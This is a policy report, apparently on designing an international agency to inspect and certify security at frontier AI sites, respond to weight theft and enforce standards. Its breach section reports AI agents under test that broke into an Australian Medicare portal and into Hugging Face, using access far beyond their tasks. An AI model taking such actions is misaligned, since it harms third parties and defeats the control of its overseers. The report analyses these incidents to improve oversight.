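| Willingness to share secrets | Fairly high | Very low | Low |
| Likely time to set up | Months | Short, once both leaders agree | Years |
| Best suited to | Warnings, certificates at high security levels | Counting chips, inspecting, giving notice of breaches | Advice, common standards, a public register |
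| Main weakness | Outsiders see it as guarding a lead | A quarrel can stop all its work | Slow decisions and more leaks |

Belfield describes the most ambitious kind of club, a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies that would train frontier models at a few heavily guarded facilities. Agreements with adversaries would come last. Allies can share intelligence and may accept one another's staff vetting, which makes SL4 and SL5 easier to reach. But cooperation is not guaranteed, even between close allies. CNA reports that on 11 October 2026 the US government lifted a block that had stopped American developers from giving the British AI Security Institute early access to their models.

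The best precedent for an agency shared by two rivals is the one Argentina and Brazil created in 1991, after both had pursued secretive nuclear programmes. Each country's inspectors visit the other's nuclear sites, and the IAEA checks both. The United States and China would find this much harder, because Argentina and Brazil had already been improving relations for several years and neither had a bomb to protect. But such an agency would not require the two governments to share intelligence. Each side could count the other's chips and receive notice of breaches, and the agency could employ equal numbers of staff from each side and give neither a casting vote. It could not give much advice, since neither government would teach the other how to keep out its own spies.

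Stubb personally prefers something like the IAEA within the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. But he wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects the idea just because it involves the UN. Støre considers the G7 and the G20, two smaller groups of large economies, more focused. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reports that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, urged member states to explore an institution of this kind.

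The main advantage of a UN agency is that it would include countries through which smugglers move chips and countries that have never trained a model but would suffer if one were stolen. But if the United States stayed out, the agency would have few frontier developers to inspect. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that President Trump has told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

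No single membership suits all seven functions. Warnings work best among governments that trust one another, but inspections are most valuable between rivals. Advice and standards reach further if everyone can take part. The founders would probably do better to divide the work than to wait for one agency that can do everything. A group of governments that already trust one another could handle warnings, the United States and China could check each other's chips, and a UN body could manage the standard and the training. Trager and colleagues similarly accept that a small group may have to begin and admit others later.

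If the work is divided, a warning that circulates only among allies may never reach a hospital in Kenya that a thief attacks with a stolen model. The club would therefore need a rule requiring it to pass on any warning an outsider needs to protect lives, with the sources removed. All the bodies would also have to use the same security levels and the same definition of an incident, or nobody could compare their findings.

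### Whether to start with advice and warnings

Advice and warnings are the easiest functions to start with. A few governments could set up an office of a few dozen people without a treaty, and it might be working within a year. It would be useful at once, because the known losses at AI companies came by fairly simple routes. Preventing them takes competent ordinary security, which advisers can teach without knowing state secrets. The office would also train people for a later inspectorate and give governments some experience of working together before they have to trust one another with more.

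The IAEA grew this way. Its 1957 statute was broad, but its inspectors only began to cover all of a country's declared nuclear material in the 1970s, after the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They gained wider rights to look for undeclared nuclear work in 1997.

Critics reply that a weak body can be worse than none because it can make bad security look acceptable. A developer at SL2 could invite the advisers, ignore their report and tell customers that an international agency had reviewed its defences. Its government could tell parliament that the problem was under control. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA has already complained that the Paris declaration is too weak. Matthias Spielkamp, head of the Berlin civil rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, objects to the Norwegian-Finnish call because a world agreement takes years to negotiate while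 the companies carry on. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reports his view that the EU and the United States could hold developers to account under existing law.

The IAEA's history supports the critics. Before the 1991 Gulf War, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong with the declared material. Iraq was running a secret weapons programme at the time, partly in buildings at one of those sites that the inspectors had no routine right to enter. The inspectors did the job states had given them, but their reports made Iraq look more trustworthy than it was. The wider powers of 1997 were largely a response to this failure.

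The critics are right that a weak agency is dangerous, mainly because of the claims it lets others make. The founders can limit that danger from the start. They could forbid any developer to advertise a visit unless it also publishes the date, the parts of the site that the advisers did not see, and the number of recommendations it has yet to carry out. They could make reporting of thefts and sabotage compulsory from the first day, since that requires no inspectors. Spielkamp's objection applies only if governments use the negotiations as an excuse not to act. The EU can enforce its AI Act while diplomats discuss an agency.

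The founding text should also set a date for certification to begin, perhaps two years after the agency opens, unless two-thirds of the members vote to postpone it. Two years would be ample for SL3, whose controls RAND estimates take up to a year to introduce. The date may deter some governments that would have joined a purely advisory body, but those governments would probably have blocked certification later as members.

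## Inspecting a site without exposing its secrets

To certify a site, the agency's inspectors have to learn enough to confirm that its defences work, including where the guards stand, who controls the keys and which flaws remain. An attacker would want the same information, and the host can't be sure whom an inspector works for. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. By the end of that year the UN had replaced the inspection commission with a new one, which employed its own inspectors instead of borrowing them from governments.

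Arms control treaties use managed access, a set of rules that let inspectors confirm a particular fact while the host shields unrelated secrets. At a chemical plant, inspectors can usually check for nerve agents without learning the recipe for a legal product. At an AI site, inspectors have to confirm the security measures, which are also what the host most needs to hide. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) lists leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of its own plan, the MIRI treaty draft. An agency can't remove this overlap, but it can limit how much any one person or government learns.

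### Who inspects

| Inspectors | Advantage | Weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| National auditors, with agency staff watching | Can see everything without telling a foreign government | May go easy on their own country's developers | Staff files, network plans, software flaws |
| Mixed teams from several states | Each side trusts some of the members | Any member may report to a spy service at home | Counting chips, measuring the outbound cap |
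| Agency staff | Use one method everywhere | Hard to recruit, and hosts may reject them | Choosing sites, drawing samples, writing the result |

Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari studied 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They found that 95 per cent of the bilateral treaties let the parties inspect each other, and that 47 per cent of the multilateral treaties used inspectors from an institution. Their data cover what the treaties provide for, so they can't show which kind of inspector leaks less.

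Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's general rules, the secretariat sends every member the names and nationalities of proposed inspectors, and members have 30 days to say whether they accept each one. The convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* sets stricter rules for challenge inspections, in which one member asks for an inspection of a place it suspects. The team may not include nationals of the requesting or inspected state. If the United States and China copied this ban, their inspections of each other would exclude nationals of the two countries with the most people who know how a frontier data centre works.

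Dividing the work by security level would be better. Up to SL3, agency staff can examine everything, because nobody claims that a site at that level can keep states out. At SL4 and SL5, the host country's own auditors would examine the full defences, while agency staff watched the auditors work, chose the samples and took a few physical measurements themselves. A rival government would have to rely on the host's auditors for much of the result. That is a real loss, but no host is likely to show a rival its complete defences.

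### Declaring and choosing a site

An inspection starts with the developer declaring each site's address, number of chips, claimed security level and cap on outbound data. Chemical inspections also start with declarations. According to DESNZ, the British energy department, the UK submits detailed declarations about its chemical plants each year, and international inspectors then visit some of the plants to check them. An AI declaration should leave out floor plans and network diagrams, which inspectors can read when they arrive.

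The agency then has to decide how much warning to give. ICAO's *The Audit Process* describes a slow, cooperative method in which the aviation agency notifies a state four to six months before a security audit, sends it a questionnaire and selects one or more airports to visit. This works for reviewing laws and training, but it gives the host plenty of time to fix or hide problems. States asked to postpone about 30 per cent of the security audits from 2022 to 2024, according to ICAO (2025), and many requests came too late for auditors to visit another state instead. At the same rate, an AI agency that made 200 visits a year would receive about 60 such requests.

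Challenge inspections are much faster. The inspected state must be told the location at least 12 hours before the team lands in the country. After the team lands, the state has up to 108 hours to let it inside. With the minimum notice, inspectors may therefore have to wait up to five days for access, or up to 39 hours at most declared plants.

Five days is a short time to dismantle a chemical weapons plant and remove the traces, but a developer could delete a forbidden copy of the weights or unplug an undeclared cable in minutes. Surprise is therefore less useful at an AI site, where inspectors would depend more on sealed instruments that keep recording between visits. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also recommend continuous monitoring as the main safeguard, with visits to investigate anything unusual.

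The agency also shouldn't wait for one state to accuse another before it inspects a site. No member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, partly because accusing another state is politically difficult. An AI agency could choose most sites at random, and an anomaly in the monitoring data could automatically trigger an extra visit. Belfield proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, which would also limit the number of sites whose secrets are at risk.

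### Entry and managed access

At a chemical site, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also limit chemical tests to checking whether listed substances are present. In exceptional cases, it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. But if the host withholds something, it must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that nothing forbidden is there. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let the team look into a room from the doorway.

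Most of these rules would work at an AI site. The host could cover the racks except for the chips' labels, and tests could give a yes or no instead of a reading. Logging off the computers would not work, because inspectors need to check them. Instead, one of the host's technicians could type commands that both sides had agreed on, and the screen could show only the answer.

The host may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of rooms instead of seeing them all. Suppose a site has 40 rooms, four of which contain a forbidden connection, and inspectors choose ten at random. They have about a 70 per cent chance of choosing at least one of the four. If the connections stay in place and inspectors make a new random choice on each of four visits, the chance rises to 99 per cent. The host keeps three-quarters of its rooms private on any one visit, but it has to let inspectors choose which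 rooms they see.

The chemical inspection rule that lets inspectors check vehicles leaving a site, but not people or their private cars, would be dangerous to copy for AI, because a disk holding a model's weights, unlike a chemical reactor, fits in a pocket. Guards at an AI site should search everyone who leaves, including the inspectors, and the host should read the inspectors' notes before they go. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that hosts have accompanied nuclear inspectors continuously for decades.

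Inspectors can monitor a site without going inside, as they did under the 1987 treaty that banned US and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. For 13 years, 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and checked every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a factory in Utah. Because they worked at the gate, both teams could confirm what came out without learning much about how it was made.

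Resident inspectors could read a sealed meter on a weight enclave's outbound link and confirm that traffic stayed below the cap, without seeing what it contained. This is like monitoring the gate of a missile plant, except that a missile can hardly leave any other way, whereas data can leave through any cable. Inspectors would therefore have to look for undeclared cables inside the site before relying on the meter, and again after any building work.

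The US nuclear regulator keeps two or more inspectors permanently at every operating reactor site, and Gekker and colleagues suggest this as a model for assessing AI companies. Two resident inspectors at each of 50 sites would require 100 people, while thirty per site would require 1,500. Resident inspectors notice small changes that visitors miss, but they may also become friendly with the staff they supervise, so the agency should move them every few years.

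### Interviews

Interviews can reveal whether people prop doors open or lend each other passes, which written rules don't show, and they need no new technology. They can also help uncover secret violations, which tend to involve several people. OpenAI publicly listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, according to Baker and colleagues. If 20 of a developer's 300 employees know about an illegal copy of the weights, inspectors who interview 30 employees at random have about an 89 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the 20. But that person may lie, and a careful violator would involve fewer people.

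Employees speak more freely if their employer isn't listening, but a spy working as an inspector could use a private conversation to recruit them. Two inspectors from different countries could conduct each interview together, in a room where the host can see them but not hear them. They would keep to agreed topics, such as whether anyone has used a key without a second person present. National auditors, not the inspectors, would ask about debts and foreign contacts, since a foreign intelligence service could use the answers for blackmail.

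Baker and colleagues would also let staff report violations confidentially and meet inspectors regularly. If everyone has the same short meeting, nobody can identify the whistleblower from the list of appointments. These methods will weaken if AI systems take over more of the work, because fewer people will know what happens at the site.

### Checking the hardware

Attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and software. It looks like ideal evidence because it covers every chip and reveals almost nothing else. A related feature, secure boot, is meant to let a chip start only with approved system software. In principle, chips could also sign certificates showing which code and data produced a model.

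Current chips don't justify that much confidence against a state. Baker and colleagues found that the makers of fast chips often trade security for speed and rarely invite leading outside researchers to attack their designs. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of this technology in 2024. A high count partly reflects how much people are looking, so a chip with fewer known flaws isn't necessarily safer. But manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in finished hardware, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

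Inspectors can examine the hardware physically instead of relying on data the chip reports about itself. They can trace cables, compare labels with the register and take a few components apart. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as deployable now, though labour-intensive. It also cites an earlier proposal for a top level of assurance that adds short-notice visits, destructive tests and continuous monitoring for deception. The proposers considered that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Checking whether a scanned chip matches its design is an open research problem.

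Scher and Thiergart argue that giving inspectors more access can often make up for immature technology. This is encouraging for an agency that has to start soon, but it exposes more of the host's secrets, because inspectors need to see more of the building when they have less trust in the chips.

The two methods work best together because attestation covers all the chips, and physical checks on a few show whether the attestation can be trusted. Inspectors can also load altered firmware onto a spare chip. If the chip still passes, they know the attestation doesn't work.

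| Claim | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The chips run approved firmware | Attestation of all chips, examination of a sample | Someone has extracted a key or altered a circuit |
| Little data can leave the enclave | A test transmission, a sealed meter, a search for cables | The site has a link that nobody found |
| Every use of a key needs two people | An attempt with only one approval, interviews | Two custodians are working together |
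| No spare copy of the weights exists | Storage records, searches, interviews | Someone has a disk at home |
| The company vets its staff | A random choice of files, read by national auditors | The files are complete but a spy has lied |
| Criminals can't break in | A supervised attack | A different team would have succeeded |

When inspectors need to analyse sensitive records, they could use what Baker and colleagues call a trusted cluster. The inspecting side supplies and secures the computers so that it can trust the results, while the host controls the room and everything that leaves it, so that only the agreed answer gets out. For example, the host could load its logs, and the cluster would report whether traffic had ever exceeded the cap. Such clusters don't exist yet for this purpose. The host could also load false logs, so inspectors would need to check the answer against the sealed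 meter.

### A supervised attack

An attack exercise tests all the defences together. A team tries to reach a dummy file the host placed in the enclave, so nobody has to touch the real weights. The guards and security staff don't know when the exercise will happen, but a safety officer can stop it.

Gekker and colleagues propose giving the team advantages that a state might spend years obtaining, such as an insider's password, access to the building, or the kind of foothold in the network that an unknown software flaw would provide. The exercise then tests the remaining defences in weeks instead of years. The agency could choose the starting point at random on the day, so that neither the team nor the host could prepare.

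A successful test attack proves that the site has a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that the site is secure, especially at the upper levels. Gekker and colleagues say that commercial teams can generally imitate OC3 attackers and some OC4 attackers, but that none can fully imitate OC5 attackers. They expect government teams with access to intelligence to do better.

A host would not let a rival government's best hackers practise attacking its most valuable model, so the attackers will usually have to come from the host's own government or a close ally. Agency staff would set the conditions and confirm whether anyone reached the file. A friendly team may not try very hard, though. Agency staff can record how many hours the team worked and which routes it tried, but they may not notice if it deliberately left out a clever attack.

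The host then repairs the flaws the team found. Gekker and colleagues give the example of two weeks to fix urgent flaws and four weeks to fix serious ones, followed by a new test. The description of a successful attack should stay with the host.

### What the report should reveal

The host needs the full findings to repair its defences, but other states don't. If they received a pass or fail for each of RAND's 262 controls for SL3, they would have a list of gaps to exploit. Even yes-or-no answers could reveal a lot to a government that chose the questions, because twenty well-chosen questions can identify one possibility out of a million. The questions should therefore be the same for every site, and no member should be able to add its own.

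If inspectors report only that a site passed, outsiders can't tell how much of the enclave they saw. In reports on challenge inspections, inspectors also assess how much access and cooperation the host gave. Inspectors of AI sites could similarly tell members the overall result, the date, and the share of planned checks they completed.

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has tried partial disclosure on a large scale. By the end of 2024 it had audited the aviation security of 188 member states, and in 2023 it audited the United States and China. ICAO gives the full report only to the audited state and to its own staff who need it. All other members see two charts, one on how well the state supervises security and one on how far it complies with the standards. ICAO says it keeps the full reports secret because published weaknesses could help people plan attacks.

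ICAO's *Limited Transparency and Significant Security Concerns* sets out a different process for dangerous gaps. The state receives written notice within 15 days of the final meeting with the auditors, then has at most 15 days to deal with the problem. If it fails, ICAO tells all members that the state has an unresolved concern, but not what the concern is. From 2022 to 2024, states dealt with 17 suspected problems before disclosure. The prospect of disclosure may encourage quick repairs, but 24 confirmed problems, in 11 states, remained unresolved at the end of 2024.

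This system also protects airports in a way that it wouldn't protect AI sites. A chart for a whole country may cover hundreds of airports, so an attacker can't use it to identify a weak one. If a country has only one frontier site, its chart would describe that site, so the host needs time to move the weights or take them offline before the agency discloses anything.

### How many people it would take

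Suppose six people visit each of 50 sites four times a year, for ten days each time. That takes 12,000 person-days a year, which 60 inspectors could cover if each spent 200 days in the field. But that would leave them almost no time for training, preparation or writing reports. If each inspector spends 25 weeks (125 working days) in the field, as in the earlier estimate, the agency needs 96 inspectors.

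Inspectors also need analysts to support them. One day of analysis for every two days in the field adds 6,000 days, or 30 analysts working 200 days each. A yearly attack exercise at each of the 50 sites, with ten testers working for three months per site, would add 125 full-time staff. The total is about 250 people, slightly fewer than the IAEA has as inspectors alone.

ICAO manages with less because it visits much less often. It carried out 84 security audits in three years, 13 of them from documents alone, while the AI agency in this example would make 200 visits a year. ICAO had 143 certified auditors on its list, and its three training courses in the same period produced 33 new candidates. At that rate, a new agency would need almost nine years to fill 96 posts.

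Testers will be the hardest staff to find, because most qualified people already work for a state. The exercise in this example takes two and a half person-years of work, while a single OC4 operation takes about 100. A leading state can run a hundred or more such operations each year, which would require about 10,000 people if the operations shared no tools. They do share tools, so the true number is smaller. The agency would have 125 testers for the whole world.

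Pay makes recruitment harder still. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Paying 125 testers $500,000 each would cost $62.5 million a year, which a few rich states could easily afford. The agency should also avoid a seven-year limit on employment like the one at the chemical weapons organisation, which drives experienced people out.

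Automated tools can already do some routine checks, such as verifying who has access to the weights. Gekker and colleagues expect that some harder assessments will need research breakthroughs that may take years. Until then, the agency could run full attack exercises only at sites that claim SL4 or above. If 15 of the 50 sites did so, it would need about 38 testers instead of 125.

### The agency as a target

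The four Russians caught spying on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in 2018 were officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. They arrived in the Netherlands on 10 April with diplomatic passports whose serial numbers were almost identical, according to Dutch News' *Russian attempt to hack chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague thwarted* (2018). DW's *Russia tried to hack OPCW, says Netherlands* (2018) reports that the equipment in their car included a hidden antenna to intercept wireless traffic from the OPCW building.

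Dutch military intelligence stopped the operation on 13 April, with help from the country's civilian service and British counterparts, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. The Russian officers had not breached the OPCW's security. The OPCW was then involved in investigating the nerve agent attack on Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury. Russia denied involvement in the attack, but it had an obvious interest in the laboratories' findings.

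Dutch counterintelligence caught the four men, and the Dutch government described protecting such organisations as its responsibility as the host. An AI agency should therefore have its headquarters in a country with a capable security service. That service would also be well placed to spy on the agency, so guarding the building should not give the host government access to the agency's files.

Less dramatic thefts can do harm too. In January 2025 ICAO confirmed that an intruder had taken about 42,000 job application records. A foreign intelligence service could use a list of everyone who has applied to become an AI inspector to choose whom to approach. A new agency would need to encrypt its files much sooner than ICAO, which began its security audits in 2002 but reported adopting an encrypted filing system for all sensitive audit information only among its improvements of 2022 to 2024.

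Encryption may fail, so the inspectorate is safest holding very little information. It should never collect the following material, even if a host offers it.

| Never collect | What a thief could do with it | What to keep instead |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, training data or code | Run or copy the model | Nothing |
| Keys and passwords | Open the enclave | A record that the two-person test worked |
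| Floor plans, network diagrams and guard rotas | Plan a break-in | The address and the date of the visit |
| Working attacks from exercises | Repeat them | The number of serious flaws and the repair dates |
| Personal files on the custodians | Bribe or blackmail them | The number of files that auditors checked |
| Failed controls, listed by site | Pick the easiest target | One overall result for each site |

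These rules differ from those for chemical weapons inspections, where the secretariat keeps the detailed findings. If the hosts keep the full reports instead, the agency can store a 32-byte cryptographic fingerprint of each one, so that no host can change its report undetected. A thief who stole the fingerprints would learn nothing about any site. If a host lost its report or refused to show it to the next inspection team, the host's certificate would lapse.

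Because the agency would hold so little information, it couldn't search old reports to see whether the same faulty lock or network card appeared at several sites. Inspectors who found a flaw in a common product would have to tell its manufacturer directly. The agency would record only the product's name, and only after a fix was available.

The agency also can't erase what inspectors remember, but it can limit how much each of them learns. In a team of six, two people might examine the doors and guards, two the network and two the handling of keys. If they kept those specialities but went to different sites each time, a spy on the team might learn a lot about doors and guards in several countries, but not enough to get into any one enclave.

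## Responding to breaches and enforcing the standard

A site can pass every inspection and still have its model weights stolen. The developer can limit how much the thief takes by responding well in the first hours, and can reduce the harm that follows by warning the right people quickly.

### The first hours and the following weeks

Suppose an alarm shows that an unknown program is sending data out of a weight enclave. At the lowest cap in the earlier illustration, copying a 2-terabyte model takes 185 days. If security staff notice after 20 days and cut the link, the thief has about 11 per cent of the weights, far too little to run the model. At the highest cap, the thief could copy the whole model in 14 hours, so staff who read the alarm the next morning may be too late to stop the theft.

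If an intruder is copying model weights, staff should cut the outbound link at once but leave the machines switched on, because their memory may hold traces of the intruder that would be lost without power. Intelligence services sometimes prefer to watch an intruder for a while to identify him. This can be sensible if he is only reading emails, but during a theft of weights the delay could let him take more of them. The developer should also check the signatures on its own copies of the model, since an intruder who could read the weights may also have altered them.

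Next, the developer has to change its passwords and keys. A thief who took encrypted weights without the key can't use them yet, but the old key will still decrypt the stolen copy even after the developer switches to a new one. The developer therefore has to re-encrypt its own weights with the new key, then destroy every copy of the old key before the thief can steal it.

Nobody can take back weights that a thief has in usable form. Biometric Update notes that a provider can't recall them once they leave its control. A bank can cancel a stolen card because every payment passes through it, but a stolen model runs on the thief's machines without contacting its developer. Even if police seize a disk, they may not know whether it held the only copy.

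After a model is stolen, the developer still has a copy and can find out what the thief will be able to do with it. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can run it on widely used programs and report the flaws to the programs' makers. If the developer starts within days, hospitals and power companies can install the fixes before the thief exploits the flaws.

Developers can also check whether a suspicious service is running their stolen model. They can train the model in advance to give an unusual answer to a secret question, then ask the service that question. This may expose a thief who sells access to the model, but not one who uses it privately. Further training may also remove the unusual answer.

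Governments and cloud companies can try to keep the thief from getting chips. If each chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, the 2-terabyte model fits on 11 chips, so two ordinary eight-chip servers can run it. A criminal group could buy or rent those. Running 1,000 copies would take about 16,000 chips, and sellers can notice and refuse an order of that size. Denying chips therefore works better against mass use, such as automated research, than against a single cyberattack.

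### The Medicare portal

All of this depends on the right people hearing about the breach. A case from Australia shows how slowly a warning can travel between two friendly countries. In an internal test, OpenAI asked one of its AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) to research public spending on medicine, and the agent broke into a website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The dates come mostly from government emails described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

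| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June (19 June in Australia) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security staff record the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 89 |
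| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 93 |

The damage was small. The agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, read some of its internal files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". Nobody stole a model, but a theft of weights would raise the same difficulty, because a company in one country would have information that authorities in another urgently needed.

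OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts" between discovering the incident and giving notice, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It could have sent a short warning before finishing its investigation, though some delay is understandable because it found the incident while reviewing billions of test and training runs. The company also sent its message to a public inbox for security tips. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* reports that staff checked that inbox once a day and that it received hoaxes.

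### What a duty to report would have changed

Under the EU code of practice, signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that their model was involved. If Australia had had the same limit, OpenAI would have had to give notice by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. If the government had then taken the portal offline within a day, the flaw would have been open for 61 days instead of 89.

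More than two-thirds of the delay would have remained, because a deadline can start only once the company notices the breach. The agency should treat monitoring as part of the reporting duty, and ask after each incident why nobody noticed it sooner. Governments that receive reports also need a duty officer. Nobody looked at OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said attackers now exploit a newly found flaw within about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

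A reporting duty can also miss the most important breaches. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it counts a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. A developer would not have to report a spy who copied a model and used it quietly. An international rule should cover any unauthorised copying of weights, even if no one is hurt.

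Australia has not yet created a reporting duty of its own, although some headlines suggest it has. On 10 November 2026 the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the case. The recommendation on reporting, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that this sets neither a rule nor a starting date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, with a regulator that can impose penalties.

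The companies are unlikely to oppose mandatory breach reporting in principle. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament they would welcome a law requiring it and that they currently decide for themselves whether to give notice, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI has also asked the US Congress for national rules that include incident reporting, as Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026) reports. The companies may still disagree with regulators about deadlines and what counts as an incident.

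Private notice and publication need separate timetables. OpenAI's framework puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for publication, which is reasonable because publishing a flaw before it is repaired helps other attackers. The victim should still be told without waiting for publication. The Australian agency also wanted silence, and its head of information security planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A victim and a company could easily agree to say nothing for years. The international agency should therefore receive a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report after 72 hours, add the case to the proposed incident register, and set the publication date itself. Rivals could send the first warning over a direct line, such as the incident channel the United States and China have announced.

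### Investigating what happened

Agents that OpenAI was testing also broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The inquiries that followed are a better model than the one in Australia, where the government published recommendations but not findings. In August, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports on the break-in on the same day that OpenAI published its report. Readers could compare OpenAI's account with the outside groups' accounts, and other developers could learn from all three.

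But OpenAI still had considerable influence over what the public saw. US Senator Josh Hawley complained that the company had "redacted many important details" and demanded answers to 16 questions, according to CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. Some redactions are necessary, since a full account could teach others how to repeat the attack. The agency's investigators should see the complete record, hear the company's objections, and then decide what to remove from the public version.

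Inquiries should examine human decisions as well as the model's behaviour. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity*, criticise press reports that the agents had gone rogue. They blame the decision to test models with reduced safeguards in a badly isolated environment. An inquiry that examined only the model's behaviour might have recommended retraining the model and left the network as it was.

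Aviation has a procedure for investigating accidents that involve several countries. The state where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the states that registered, designed and built it may take part. Investigators aim to publish a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year. Their task is to prevent accidents rather than assign blame, which makes witnesses more willing to talk. An AI agency could copy this procedure for accidents and careless losses, but theft by a foreign state is different because the victim will mainly want to know who did it.

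### Naming the attacker

Attribution means establishing who carried out an attack. Investigators first trace the machines the attackers used, then try to identify the people who controlled them, and finally ask whether a government directed those people. The first step relies on technical evidence such as server addresses, reused code and the hours the attackers worked. Intelligence services usually need intercepted messages, an informant, or access to the attackers' own computers to establish whether a government was directing them.

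Governments rarely publish their best evidence of who carried out a cyberattack, because doing so would show the attacker how they got it. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, the FBI released only a few technical details, and many independent specialists were unconvinced. The New York Times later reported that the NSA had been inside North Korean networks before the attack. If that is right, the government couldn't publish its best evidence without revealing that access.

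Attackers also plant false clues. Malicious software that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained traces that pointed to North Korean hackers. In 2020 US prosecutors charged officers of Russia's military intelligence agency with the attack. A government that had retaliated on the basis of those traces would have punished the wrong country.

AI may make it harder to identify who is behind an attack. In 2025 Anthropic found a campaign in which its coding agent had done an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work of spying on about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the attackers' tools were mostly open source, so the distinctive code that often identifies a group was largely missing. Anthropic had records of what the attackers had asked its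 model to do, but a developer has no such records when attackers run a stolen model on their own machines.

An international body can name a culprit if its members authorise it to. In June 2018, members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, voted 82 to 24 to have its staff identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Two years later, the investigators concluded from soil samples, bomb fragments and witness accounts that the Syrian air force had carried out three attacks in 2017. In a theft of model weights, most of the evidence is in the victim's own records. The victim could alter those records, so the accused state could claim they were faked.

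At first, the agency's investigators could limit themselves to confirming that a theft took place, which model was stolen and roughly how the thief got in, and leave any accusation to governments. Other states would then at least know that the victim had not invented the breach.

### What makes companies comply

Identifying who stole a model leaves the weakness they exploited in place, so the agency also needs ways to make developers and governments meet the standard. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven US regimes that enforce security rules in sectors such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The RAND team found that successful regimes share four elements: an institution with enough authority and expertise, clear requirements, checks on whether companies meet them, and penalties for those that don't. When one element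 was weak, fewer companies complied and gaps in security were more common.

In July 2023 the US Congress let the law behind its rules for high-risk chemical plants expire. Inspectors lost their power to enter the plants or enforce the rules, although the dangerous chemicals were still there. An AI agency whose mandate needed renewal every few years could lose its powers in the same way, especially if one large member could block the renewal.

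Mitch and colleagues compare several ways to get AI developers to meet a security standard. They expect legally binding standards to achieve the most security and compliance, at the highest cost to industry. They rank security requirements for companies that sell to the government second, an industry-run certificate third, and voluntary cooperation last. These rankings are expert judgements, since nobody has tried the approaches on AI developers. For breaches of binding standards, they suggest penalties that start with a plan to correct the fault and rise through fines and public disclosure to a suspension of operations.

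Federal agencies or industry consortia set up all seven regimes, which operated within one country. An international agency could write requirements and check whether developers meet them, but most of its penalties would have to come from governments and companies that control something developers need.

| Means | Who can apply it | Against whom | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a certificate | The agency | Sites that applied for one | Secret and military sites never apply |
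| Refusing chips | States that control chips or the machines for making them | Buyers abroad | The buyer has enough chips or makes its own |
| Restricting exports of models | The developer's government | Developers under its laws | It hurts customers and allies, and thieves ignore it |
| EU fines and recalls | The European Commission | Companies with models on the EU market | The company leaves the market, or the model is military |
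| Exclusion from a shared network | The network's owners, or governments that can give them orders | The network's users | Users lie about their security or build another network |

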